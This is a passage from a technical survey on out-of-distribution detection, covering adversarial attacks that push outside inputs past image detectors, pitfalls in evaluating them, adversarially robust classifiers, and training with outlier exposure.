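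No attack published in 2025 or 2026 seems to target the newest diffusion-based OOD detectors, such as DUO from Javid and colleagues or EigenScore. The closest work is by Jiang and colleagues, who attacked detectors that distinguish real photographs from AI-generated images. These detectors also rely on reconstruction error, but in their case generated images have the smaller error. They tested three detection methods, training one detector per method for each of four image generators. With 100 attack steps and a budget of 8 levels, the accuracy of all twelve detectors fell from good to nearly zero.

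They attribute this to the signal being small. In DIRE, a method that follows the diffusion ODE from the image to noise and back, the attack changed the map of reconstruction errors by about 90 percent of its original size. This explanation may only partly apply to OOD detectors, because the difference between a photograph and a house number is much larger than the traces left by an image generator. DUO also measures how strongly the network's features respond to random perturbations, and no one has shown how hard it is to control both this response and the reconstruction error. It would be risky to assume that DUO is robust just because no attack on it exists.

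### How a weak test makes a detector look robust

An attack only shows what one search found. If the search was poor, the attacked AUROC is too high and the detector looks more robust than it is. This is easy to overlook because a failed attack is the result the detector's builder hoped for.

The most basic mistake is to test a detector with an attack that ignores it. *PixelDefend* reports that images altered to fool a classifier usually have a much lower PixelCNN likelihood than ordinary images, so a likelihood threshold catches them. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* confirms this for attackers who do not know about the threshold, but reports that the threshold no longer helped once the attack included the likelihood in its objective.

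#### Flat regions and misleading gradients

PGD needs a nonzero gradient to follow. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) found in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* that the gradient is often zero around inputs outside the training distribution. The classifiers use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. Far from the training data, all the units in a layer can output zero at once, so small changes to the image have no effect and the gradient is exactly zero. This is unlikely around normal inputs, since a good classifier has to react to them. An attack that works well on normal images can therefore fail on outside ones even when the detector isn't robust.

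On handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 of the brightness range, the usual random start often made the attack worse by moving the image into a flat region. Bitterwolf and colleagues tried starting within 0.01 of the original, and also from a copy with the contrast raised as far as the budget allowed, which was more likely to have a nonzero gradient. Whenever a step failed to raise the confidence, they undid it and halved the step size. After each successful step, they increased the step size by 10 percent.

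A flow's likelihood is less prone to this because the network is invertible, so any change to the input changes its code. But if the software replaces very small probabilities with a fixed minimum, the score becomes flat around the noise images where the attack starts. An auditor can detect this by counting the starting inputs at which the gradient is zero.

Even when gradients exist, they can point in a poor direction. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore used transfer attacks, in which inputs optimised against one model are used to attack another. For each model, they restarted PGD from the best inputs found against every other model. Without these attacks, one of the methods they tested would have appeared much more robust than it was.

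Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested their detector on images made to attack a competing detector, and vice versa. They also ran Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. Both attacks were somewhat weaker than PGD with full access to the model, as expected. If an attack with less information does better than PGD, the gradients are misleading and the PGD result is not evidence of robustness.

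Jiang and colleagues' transfer results show why an attack that seems to succeed also needs checking. When the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator the detector was trained on, detection accuracy averaged about 50 percent on an even mix of real and generated images. But the detectors generally put all the attacked images into one class. If that class was "generated", the attack did not help a forger pass off a fake as real.

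#### Steps and random scores

No fixed number of steps is enough for every model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues varied the number for their adversarially trained classifier and found that the average AUROC under the into-distribution attack levelled off quickly. It was 80.15% with 5 steps, 79.59% with 40 and 79.56% with 120. When Pope and colleagues ran the opposite attack on RealNVP, an undefended flow trained on celebrity faces, the average score rose from 2.9 bits per dimension to 14.3 after 10 steps, 17.9 after 20 and 24.9 after 50, and was still rising when they stopped. A 10-step test would have been almost sufficient for the classifier but far too weak for the flow.

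A detector that adds random noise should be tested with an attack that accounts for the randomness. AdvRAD draws new noise for every image, so a gradient from a single draw partly reflects noise that the detector will not use again. When Cao and colleagues averaged each gradient over 20 draws, AdvRAD's AUROC on ViSA, a second set of product photographs, fell from 81.3% to 73.9%. For cashews it fell from 72.4% to 51.2%.

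#### Testing the attack itself

A few checks can expose a faulty attack. On the two-dimensional Gaussian above, the code should reduce the penalty from 52 to 1.55. A larger budget should never give a worse result, because it still permits everything the smaller one does. If the attack can't reach the scores of normal inputs even with no limit on the budget, the search is at fault, since the attack could in principle turn the outside input into a normal one.

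The counting limit is also useful for detecting impossibly strong attack results. If typical noise appears to reach 3 bits per dimension with a budget of 8 levels, there is an error. For example, the attacked values may not be whole numbers, or the likelihood may lack the correction for rescaled inputs.

### When the attacked input becomes normal

A budget can also be too large. Liang and colleagues attacked JEM, an energy-based model that is also a classifier, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. When they started from random noise, many of the results looked like CIFAR-10 images, so they started from the coloured spiral instead. It would have been wrong to count those images as successful attacks, because the detector is supposed to accept images that look like CIFAR-10.

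This is unsurprising given their budget, which was an L2 distance of 10 with pixel values from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 photograph and a noise image of the same size are typically about 21 apart, so the attacker could go almost halfway from the noise to the photograph, blending it in at nearly half strength. When Pope and colleagues attacked noise, they let each value change by at most 8 levels, which allows a total L2 distance of 1.7, or about 8 percent of the way.

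Still, not every model turns noise into photographs when the budget allows. Liang and colleagues point out that training energy-based models resembles training against the attack, because it searches for inputs with high likelihood and then lowers their likelihood. If a model's gradient leads to real images, that is a point in the model's favor and should not be counted as a failure in the AUROC.

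The right radius depends on the data. Bitterwolf and colleagues used 0.3 of the brightness range for handwritten digits, whose white strokes stay visible on black after such a change, but only 0.03 for house numbers and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. If the radius is very small, the detector may pass the test only because the attacker could barely change the inputs. Reporting results for a range of radii, with samples of the attacked inputs, lets readers judge at what radius the inputs are no longer outside the data.

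Some starting inputs may belong to the normal data even before the attack. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested digit classifiers on handwritten letters and noted that people cannot always distinguish an "i" or an "l" from a 1. No detector should reach 100% on such a test, with or without an attack.

### What to report

A claim that a detector withstands into-distribution attacks should come with the following information.

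- The exact score and threshold, including any rescaling, added noise or purification, and whether the attacker computed gradients through all of it.
- The source and number of the starting inputs, and how many of them the detector accepted before the attack.
- The norm and radius of the budget in colour levels, whether the attacked values are whole numbers, and results for several radii up to one at which the detector fails.
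- Results with only the outside inputs attacked. Results with attacked normal inputs belong in a separate column.
- The attacker's objective: the highest likelihood for a one-sided threshold, a normal likelihood for a two-sided test, and a joint objective if the detector uses several scores.
- The number of steps, the step size and the number of restarts, with a curve showing that more steps no longer help.
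- For a random score, the number of draws behind each gradient, and a final score from fresh draws.
- The share of starting inputs with a zero gradient, and what the attacker did about them.
- Results of a transfer attack and a gradient-free attack, and the worst result for each input across all the attacks.
- The AUROC before and after the attack. The usual formula gives half credit for ties, so a detector that gives every input the same score gets 50%. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend also computing a version that gives no credit for them.
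- The share of attacked inputs that pass at the threshold in actual use, because an attacker can submit the ones that pass and discard the rest.
- Sample images, and judgements by people that the attacked inputs are still outside the distribution.

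## Using a robust classifier instead: what it does with inputs it never saw

Condessa and Kolter's second reason for putting off the into-distribution attack was that even robust classifiers mislabel images unlike any they trained on. *Provably robust deep generative models* gives no evidence for this claim and leaves its citation brackets empty. The claim is worth testing, because someone whose density model fails could switch to a robust classifier and reject every input it classifies with low confidence.

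### What adversarial training promises

An image classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

p(k|x) = exp(f_k(x)) / Σ exp(f_j(x))

The largest of these is the classifier's confidence. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on labelled photographs, usually the negative log-probability of the correct class. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the budget:

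E[ max loss(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

At each training step, PGD searches for the change to a photograph that raises the loss the most, and the network then learns from the changed photograph with its original label. If training succeeds, the network's predicted label stays the same within a distance ε of each training photograph, and usually of new photographs of the same kind.

With a budget of 8 colour levels, each of these balls holds at most 17³⁰⁷² images, so the balls around CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs together hold at most about one in 10³⁶¹³ of all possible images. Two classifiers that give the same outputs inside the balls have the same training loss, whatever they do elsewhere. But the same weights process every image, so a classifier's behaviour outside the balls is not random and depends on how the network extrapolates.

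### Confidence far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that most common classifiers approach certainty as inputs move far from the training data. The theorem covers networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

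Take any input x and multiply it by a growing factor α, so that it moves outwards along a ray. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot leave one and later return to it. Since there are only finitely many, the ray must at some point enter a region that it never leaves. From then on,

f_k(αx) = α · (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are constants of that region. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of every other class by an amount proportional to α, and its probability tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have the same v_k in the region. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that normal training would break this condition, unless the output is constant anyway.

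A classifier with a single input value shows that robust training does not prevent high confidence far from the training data. Suppose class A has training inputs at 1 and class B at 2, and the logit of B minus the logit of A is 4 · max(0, x) − 6. The boundary lies at 1.5. An attacker with a budget of 0.4 can move the inputs no closer to it than 1.4 and 1.6, so the classifier is robust at both training inputs. At x = 10 the difference is 34, and the classifier assigns the input to B with confidence of about 1 − 2 · 10⁻¹⁵, although no training input was near 10. For negative x, max(0, x) is zero and the difference stays at −6. Both logits are flat there, which is the exception in the theorem, but the confidence in A is still 99.75%.

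The density of a normalizing flow made of linear pieces would fall towards zero along the same ray where the classifier becomes certain. In the last region on the ray, the code is z = αAx + b with an invertible matrix A, so its length grows without limit as α increases. The log-density is −‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, so it falls towards minus infinity.

Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to make classifiers less confident, does not help because the gap between the logits still grows without limit. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which do become less confident far from the training data. Their logits are sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, and the network gives the classes nearly equal probabilities.

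The theorem does not directly apply to images, because colour values have a maximum and an image therefore cannot move arbitrarily far along a ray. To test what happens with images, Hein and colleagues multiplied uniform noise by a growing factor until an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. The results were no longer valid images, but when they were clipped to the permitted range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about seven out of eight values to the maximum, so a typical clipped image is mostly white. Plain likelihood also favours images of nearly constant colour, so detectors based on classifier confidence and on likelihood may accept some of the same images.

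### Attacking robust classifiers with unseen images

Sehwag and colleagues attacked 11 robust classifiers for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, starting from images outside the training data. They used five sources of outside images for each dataset. For each image, they picked a random target class other than the network's original prediction and used PGD to push the image toward that class. They also tried the hardest target, the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. The table gives the results, in percent, for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and a budget of 8 levels. VOC12 is another collection of photographs.

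| Starting images | Average confidence before the attack | Reached a random target | Reached the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 93 | 22.9 | 5.1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 74 | 44.9 | 4.9 |
| Internet photographs | 74 | 46.3 | 12.2 |
| VOC12 photographs | 75 | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 52 | 87.9 | 7.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 81 | 5.1 | 0.0 |

An attacker who started from noise reached a random target almost four times as often as one who started from a normal photograph. The gap was much larger for the robust digit classifier, where the attack succeeded on 1.5% of digits but on 95 to 100% of images from the other sources.

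Sehwag and colleagues found the same problem in a provably robust digit classifier, which was trained to minimise a proved upper bound on the loss within each ball. With a budget of 0.1 of the brightness range, the attack succeeded on 0.6% of digits and 79.0% of noise images. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only the neighbourhoods of digits.

These rates do not directly measure how often a detector would fail. To pass a confidence threshold, an attacker can use whichever class is easiest and does not have to reach a particular one. The digits in the last row rarely reached their target, but the CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence on them already averaged 81% before the attack, so some may pass a detector unchanged. Reaching the target is also not always enough, because a strict threshold would reject some of the successful noise images, whose confidence averaged 86%, compared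 with 93% for unattacked photographs.

### How well robust classifiers detect outside images

The AUROC avoids these difficulties. Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured it for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds a separate penalty for changes an attack causes in the classifier's output. The penalty applies only to CIFAR-10 photographs. The detector's score depends on how evenly the classifier spreads its probability over the classes. The attack budget was 8 levels, and AUROCs are in percent.

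| Outside images | Unattacked | After the into-distribution attack |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 80.1 | 67.3 |
| Places | 78.1 | 64.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 77.0 | 64.1 |
| Textures | 73.7 | 63.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.7 | 58.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 51.6 | 45.9 |

The attack lowers the robust classifier's AUROC by 6 to 14 points. Under the same attack, the AUROC of a non-robust classifier trained with outlier exposure fell to about 1% on average. So adversarial training on photographs also provides some resistance around other kinds of images, even though the training objective doesn't include this, probably because it makes the network less sensitive to small changes in general. But the robust classifier's results are mediocre even without the attack, and on handwritten digits it is hardly better than guessing.

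Lyons Keenan and colleagues also built a two-dimensional example in which a perfect robust detector exists. Two squares contain the normal classes and two others contain outside inputs. They trained a small network on attacked normal inputs and unattacked outside ones. The network correctly labelled normal inputs under every permitted change, but some outside inputs could evade detection after a small change. When they also attacked the outside inputs during training, this weakness disappeared. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) likewise notes that small changes can make adversarially trained classifiers mistake anomalies for normal images and normal images for anomalies.

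Robust training does help with the related task of recognising normal photographs that have been altered. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that robust training reduced one detector's false positive rate from 93.6% to 32.2% at an L2 budget of 0.5, while the detector still caught at least 99% of the altered images. Adversarial training applies here because these images start from normal photographs.

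#### The cost in ordinary detection

On unattacked images, robust training usually makes detection worse. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detection methods on 56 ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture but different training. Some were adversarially trained with different L∞ budgets. With a budget of zero, accuracy was 75.9% and AUROC was 88.9%. A budget of 1 level reduced these to 72.1% and 85.9%, and a budget of 8 levels reduced them to 54.6% and 70.6%.

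According to Krumpl and colleagues, adversarial training narrows the gaps between logits, so normal images stand out less by their confidence. Scores based on confidence worsened the most. Those based on distances between internal features worsened less, so they may be better for a builder who wants to keep a robust classifier, but the study did not test any of the methods under attack.

Adversarial training tends to produce weights at which a slight change sharply raises the loss. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue that this damages the features from which detectors compute their scores. Their method seeks weights around which the loss stays low, and it needs no outside images. They report an AUROC gain of 7.47% with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and 10.18% with CIFAR-100, compared with an earlier method that does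 train on outside images. These gains are averages over unattacked images and five kinds of attack, which target normal images as well as outside ones, so they do not show the effect of the into-distribution attack alone. Still, they suggest that part of the weakness of robust classifiers comes from poor optimisation and would remain even with outside examples.

### Classifying with a density for each class

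One could also combine the two approaches by learning a density p(x|y) for each class y. The classifier picks the class with the highest p(x|y)·p(y) and rejects an input that is unlikely under every class. The hope is that any change that causes a wrong label also lowers the likelihood, making the attack detectable.

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen et al., 2019) gives an example in which a nearly perfect model fails in this respect. In a version with numbers filled in, the inputs have 1,000 dimensions and the two classes are equally common. Class A lies between radius 1 and 1.1, except for one input in a million, which is inside radius 1. Class B lies between radius 2 and 3, except for one input in 10¹², which is also inside radius 1. The model is exact for B, but for A it spreads the probability evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.1.

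In 1,000 dimensions the inner ball has only about 10⁻⁴¹ of the larger ball's volume, so the even spread is almost correct. The KL divergence from the data to the model is about 0.00004 nats. Inside radius 1, however, the model gives class A a share of 10⁻⁴¹ and class B a share of 10⁻¹², so it labels every input there as B with near certainty, when A is actually a million times more likely. An attacker can move almost any class A input inwards by 0.1, which changes the label to B and raises the likelihood. The model can be this wrong because so few data points lie inside radius 1 that the error adds almost nothing to the training loss.

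Another problem with real models is that the label hardly affects the likelihood. Encoding one of ten classes takes 3.3 bits, while encoding a CIFAR-10 photograph takes about 10,000. A version of Glow with a separate Gaussian for each class reached only 56.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Fetaya and colleagues raised this to 84.0% with a redesigned model, but the likelihood worsened by 0.06 bits per dimension. Even when such a model assigns 99.999% probability to the right class, switching to a wrong one lowers the log-likelihood by only about 20 bits. This is far less than the ordinary variation between photographs, so an image paired with the wrong label does not look like an outlier.

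They then attacked normal images, aiming for a wrong label and a likelihood above the detection threshold. A gradient attack succeeded on at most 6% of CIFAR-10 images. The boundary attack, which uses no gradients and starts from a real image of the target class, succeeded on all of them within a tiny L2 distance of 33/255, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Testing with only the gradient attack would therefore have made the CIFAR-10 model look robust. The boundary attack never succeeded on handwritten digits.

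Fetaya and colleagues trace the difference to images that lie between two real ones. A blend of two digits is much less likely under the model than either digit, so the attack's path crosses a region that the detector rejects. Blending two photographs, by contrast, produces an image more likely than either. This is probably another case of the model assigning higher likelihood to smooth images, since blending averages out contrast and detail. A double exposure of a cat and a truck, which belongs to neither class, can therefore pass the likelihood test and receive a confident label without an attack.

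### What a robust classifier's gradient draws

There is also evidence that robust classifiers encode some information about what images look like. Following an ordinary classifier's gradient from noise towards "ship" produces an image that still looks like noise, but following a robust classifier's gradient often produces a recognisable ship. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports an Inception Score of 7.50 for such images on CIFAR-10. This score uses another network to rate quality and variety, and higher is better.

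They explain the effect by treating the classifier as an energy-based model. From the logits they define two energies:

E(x, y) = −f_y(x)

E(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x))

E(x, y) is the energy of an image together with a label, and E(x) is the energy of the image alone. The classification loss equals E(x, y) − E(x). During adversarial training, the attack finds points near a photograph where E(x, y) is high, and the update lowers it there. The energy therefore becomes low and flat around real photographs, so descending it from elsewhere can lead towards them. Training with random noise has a similar but weaker effect. Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on photographs with strong random noise added, and these classifiers also produced recognisable cars, birds and ships.

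This is real information about the data, but the loss does not determine p(x), which a detector needs. Adding the same function c(x) to every logit leaves the class probabilities and the loss unchanged, but it changes E(x), which stands for −log p(x) up to a constant, by −c(x). The same classification loss is therefore compatible with any density over images. Zhu and colleagues observed the consequence in training, where updates sometimes raised E(x) and sometimes lowered it, with no clear trend.

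Bayes' rule shows which features the gradient can draw. For a perfect classifier,

∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x|y) − ∇ log p(x)

so the gradient towards "ship" points to whatever makes an image more typical of ships than of images in general. Whatever all photographs have in common cancels out. Zhu and colleagues got better images by dropping E(x) from the gradient, and reached an Inception Score of 8.80 by also training the network to maximise log p(x). That second step supplies what classification leaves out and makes the network partly a density model.

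A robust classifier also does not require recognisable features to be confident. In experiments by Sehwag and colleagues, 87.9% of noise images were classified as their target class after a change of at most 8 levels, which is far too small to produce a recognisable cat or ship. Recognisable features appear when the search is allowed to make much larger changes.

### Where the parallel holds and where it breaks

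Condessa and Kolter are right that robust training provides no direct signal about inputs outside the data. This applies to both densities and classifiers, because robust training of either one searches for the worst case only around training examples. The two-dimensional experiment isolates this cause, since the detector became robust around outside inputs only when training included attacks on them.

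The comparison fails when an input has no correct class. Every class is wrong for a house number, but a CIFAR-10 classifier's ten class probabilities must still sum to one. This constraint applies to each image separately, so high confidence on one image does not limit confidence on any other, and a classifier could be certain about every possible image.

A density model has a correct output for the house number, a very low value, and its probabilities over all images must sum to one. The same counting argument that limited the attack on noise shows that a detector that accepts scores of 3.5 bits per dimension or lower, however poor its model, can accept at most about one in 10⁴¹⁶¹ of all possible images. The failures of robust classifiers are therefore weak evidence about densities, and these classifiers also resist the attack better than the comparison suggests.

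This limit still does not determine the density at any particular image. The examples of Zhang and colleagues showed that a model can wrongly make a few images from outside the data more likely than normal ones with almost no increase in training loss. Testing randomly drawn images would never reveal such an error, but an attacker who starts close to one of those few images and follows the gradient might find it.

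## Finding training examples for everything outside the data

The obvious way to control a detector's score outside the normal data is to train it on examples it should reject. The space outside the data is far too large to sample evenly, so the builder has to choose a small part of it, such as random noise, altered copies of the normal data, a large collection of other photographs, or images generated for the purpose. This choice affects the results more than the training method does.

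### What a detector learns from its outliers

Suppose a network is trained to tell normal examples from a set of outliers. A share π of the training examples is normal, and d(x) is the network's estimate of the probability that x is normal. The usual loss is

−π · E_in[log d(x)] − (1 − π) · E_out[log(1 − d(x))]

A single input x contributes −a·log d − b·log(1 − d), where a = π·p(x|in) and b = (1 − π)·p(x|out). Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives −a/d + b/(1 − d) = 0, and hence d = a/(a + b). With r(x) = p(x|in)/p(x|out), the best possible output is

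d(x) = r(x) / (r(x) + λ), where λ = (1 − π)/π

This rises with r(x) for any λ, so the detector ranks inputs by the density ratio, whatever mix of normal examples and outliers the builder uses. Le Lan and Dinh recommend the same ratio, and its denominator is the distribution the builder chose.

For example, a roadside camera's normal images might be 80 percent vehicles, 18 percent empty road and 2 percent static from a loose cable. One builder trains a detector using mostly static as the outliers, and another uses photographs of roads from the web.

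| Image | Share of normal data | Share of static set | Ratio | Share of web set | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.80 | 0.01 | 80 | 0.10 | 8 |
| Empty road | 0.18 | 0.01 | 18 | 0.89 | 0.2 |
| Static | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 |

If each builder trains on equal numbers of normal images and outliers, an image is more likely normal than not when its ratio of normal density to outlier density exceeds 1. The detector trained with static as its outliers gives the empty road a 95 percent chance of being normal, and the one trained with web photographs gives it 17 percent. They also disagree about static, which the first detector classifies as an outlier and the second as normal. Both detectors are optimal for their training sets, so more data of the same kinds would not make them agree.

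If an input occurs in neither set, as is true of nearly every possible image, a and b are both zero and the loss does not constrain d(x).

### Noise and altered copies

Uniform noise gives every possible image some chance of appearing, so the denominator is never zero. But El-Yaniv and Nisenson's result implies that a detector trained against uniform noise only ranks inputs by their density under the normal data.

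In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) trained a detector to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from noise. Its loss fell almost to zero within a few epochs, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 100%. On seven other kinds of images from outside the data, its AUROC averaged 45.9%, slightly worse than guessing. A PixelCNN++ estimates an equivalent score in theory, but the two methods disagreed widely. The noise-trained detector scored 71.2% on house numbers and 34.7% on pictures of classrooms, while PixelCNN++ scored 7.1% and 89.0%. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute these differences to chance, because noise practically never produces a real image, so neither method learns much about real images from outside the data.

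Altered copies of normal images lie much closer to the data, but a network can learn to recognise only the alteration. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) added noise to training images and used the results as outliers. The classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new kinds of outside input. Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced 10 percent of the pixels, as Ren and colleagues had done for their likelihood ratio. A detector trained on these copies recognised pure noise perfectly but averaged only 52.9% on the other seven kinds of image.

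They also reran the likelihood ratio itself with the original code and settings. They got an AUROC of 12.6% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, whereas Ren and colleagues had reported 93.1%. The poor result that Kamkari and colleagues got with a flow may therefore have more to do with how fragile the method is than with flows.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using real data from elsewhere, a method they named outlier exposure. It adds a second term to the training loss:

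E_in[L(f(x), y)] + λ · E_out[L_OE(f(x′))]

L is the original loss on a normal input x with label y, and x′ comes from a large auxiliary dataset. For a classifier, L_OE is the cross-entropy between the classifier's prediction and equal probabilities for all classes, so training lowers its confidence on the auxiliary images. The test data come from other datasets not used for training or tuning.

The auxiliary data for the CIFAR classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Training on these outliers raised the average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and from 73.1% to 87.9% with CIFAR-100. The outliers did not have to resemble the test inputs. A house-number classifier trained with natural images as outliers got better at rejecting emojis and letters from street signs. The method also worked on text. On a collection of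 film reviews, using Wikipedia sentences as outliers raised the AUROC from 61.6% to 89.3%.

#### Teaching a density model about outliers

The same idea works for generative models. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a PixelCNN++ on pairs of a CIFAR-10 photograph and an auxiliary image with the loss

max(0, D + nll(x_in) − nll(x_out))

where nll is the negative log-likelihood and D is the number of pixels. The loss is zero once the photograph's log-likelihood exceeds the outlier's by at least one unit per pixel. The table gives the AUROC in percent on data the model had not trained on.

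| Outside inputs | Ordinary PixelCNN++ | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| LSUN scenes | 76.4 | 90.9 |
| Places | 74.8 | 89.3 |
| Textures | 69.4 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.4 | 68.5 |
| Noise with only two values | 44.2 | 56.5 |
| House numbers | 15.8 | 75.8 |

Zhang and colleagues' PixelCNN++ learned to reject the outside images it had trained on, but here much of the improvement carries over to images from other sources. Even so, a threshold strict enough to catch 95 percent of the house numbers would also reject 87 percent of normal photographs, down from 99 percent. Serrà and colleagues' complexity correction, used with Glow, did better on this pair without training on any outliers. Detection of the two-valued noise remained close to chance, presumably because a collection of web pictures contains nothing like it.

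A word-level language model was trained on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Training it to also assign equal probability to every possible next word on Wikipedia text raised its AUROC from 81.2% to 99.2%.

#### Variety and shortcuts

The variety of the auxiliary dataset matters more than its size. Hendrycks and colleagues often used only about 1 percent of the 80 million images, and 50,000 gave nearly the same results. To test variety, they trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes as outliers and measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which is sensitive to false alarms when outside inputs are rare. The area was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, after which more classes hardly helped. For CIFAR-100 classifiers, CIFAR-10's ten classes were almost useless as outliers.

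A narrow outlier set fails in the same way as noise. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a detector to separate CIFAR-10 from house numbers alone, it scored 100% on house numbers but averaged 58.5% on seven other kinds of input. Even a varied set can fail if an irrelevant detail distinguishes it from the normal images. They found that when the outliers were resized with a different interpolation method from the normal images, the detector reached perfect training accuracy by recognising the resizing, and learned nothing that helped on other datasets. A perfect score on the training outliers is therefore a reason to check how both sets were prepared.

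When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to outliers that were hard to tell from normal images, detection improved on the hardest test inputs but became slightly worse on noise.

### Different methods, the same quantities

Outlier exposure is one of several methods for training on outliers, and papers often present them as competing methods. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what each would learn with unlimited data and a perfect fit. The results can all be expressed using two probabilities: p(in|x), the probability that x comes from the normal data rather than the outliers, and p(k|x, in), the probability that x belongs to class k if it is normal.

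Two scores are equivalent if one is a strictly increasing function of the other, since they then rank all inputs identically. In this sense, p(in|x) is equivalent to the density ratio and to the score of energy-based detection, which trains a classifier to have low energy on normal images and high energy on outliers. If a classifier has an additional "background" class for outliers, one minus the probability of that class is also an equivalent score.

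Outlier exposure leads to a different score. At a given x, an optimal classifier predicts the average of the label distributions it was trained towards there. If there are K classes, this is

p(k|x) = p(in|x) · p(k|x, in) + (1 − p(in|x)) / K

The confidence is the largest of these values, so the score is

p(in|x) · (max p(k|x, in) − 1/K) + 1/K

An input therefore needs both to resemble the normal data and to have a clear class. Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a classifier trained to identify which country issued a one-euro coin, using poker chips as outliers. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the correct prediction for a photograph of that side is equal probability for all countries. This is also the target for a poker chip, so outlier exposure cannot distinguish the two. A classifier with a background class can do so, even if the score is the highest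 probability among the real classes, which estimates p(in|x) · max p(k|x, in).

They then trained the methods in nearly the same way on CIFAR-10, with OpenImages, a large collection of photographs, as the outliers. The table shows the percentage of outside images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95 percent of normal images pass. The average is over seven kinds of outside image.

| Method | Quantity estimated | Average | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
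|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | Class confidence | 53.0 | 47.9 | 60.4 |
| Energy-based detection | p(in\|x) | 18.6 | 10.4 | 65.6 |
| Background class | p(in\|x) | 18.8 | 2.4 | 72.0 |
| Background class | p(in\|x) · max p(k\|x, in) | 16.5 | 7.5 | 55.2 |
| Outlier exposure | Confidence formula above | 15.2 | 9.6 | 54.1 |

On average, all four methods that use outliers do far better than the ordinary classifier and differ little from one another. Across five combinations of normal data and outliers, the averages for outlier exposure, background classes and a classifier trained jointly with a separate normal-or-outlier output were all between 18.4 and 19.6 percent. The equivalences assume a perfect fit, so they did not guarantee these results. For an unknown situation, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend multiplying p(in|x) by the highest class probability.

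The last column shows the effect of the denominator. The two methods that estimate only p(in|x) reject fewer CIFAR-100 images than a classifier trained without outliers. CIFAR-100 comes from the same source as CIFAR-10, so its images probably look more like CIFAR-10 than like OpenImages, and a detector trained to distinguish those two datasets accepts them.

### Normal images among the outliers

A large collection of web photographs will contain cats and trucks, which are normal for a CIFAR-10 detector. The density ratio shows what this contamination does. If a share c of the outlier set follows the normal distribution exactly, the ratio becomes

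r′ = r / ((1 − c) + c·r)

This ratio still rises with r, so with unlimited data the ranking would not change. But it can no longer exceed 1/c. With 1 percent contamination, even a perfectly normal image is at most 100 times as common in the normal data as among the outliers.

Contamination concentrated in one class does more damage. Suppose trucks make up 10 percent of the normal data and 5 percent of the outliers, and look the same in both. Their ratio is then 2, while other normal images keep much higher ratios. If trucks have lower ratios than all other normal images, a threshold that rejects 5 percent of normal inputs will reject half of all trucks. The overall false alarm rate is still 5 percent, so an auditor should also check the rate for each class. Lowering the threshold to accept the trucks would also accept any outside image with a ratio above 2.

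Hendrycks and colleagues removed from 80 Million Tiny Images every image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets, and removed from the 22,000-class version of ImageNet every image in the 1,000-class version. This keeps out exact copies, but other photographs of things in the CIFAR classes, such as cats and trucks, can remain. Neither their main experiments nor those of Bitterwolf and colleagues vary the amount of this contamination, so its effect in practice remains unclear. Contamination is easier to avoid when the images are labeled. In one experiment, Bitterwolf and colleagues used nine groups of ImageNet animal classes as the normal data and the remaining ImageNet classes as outliers.

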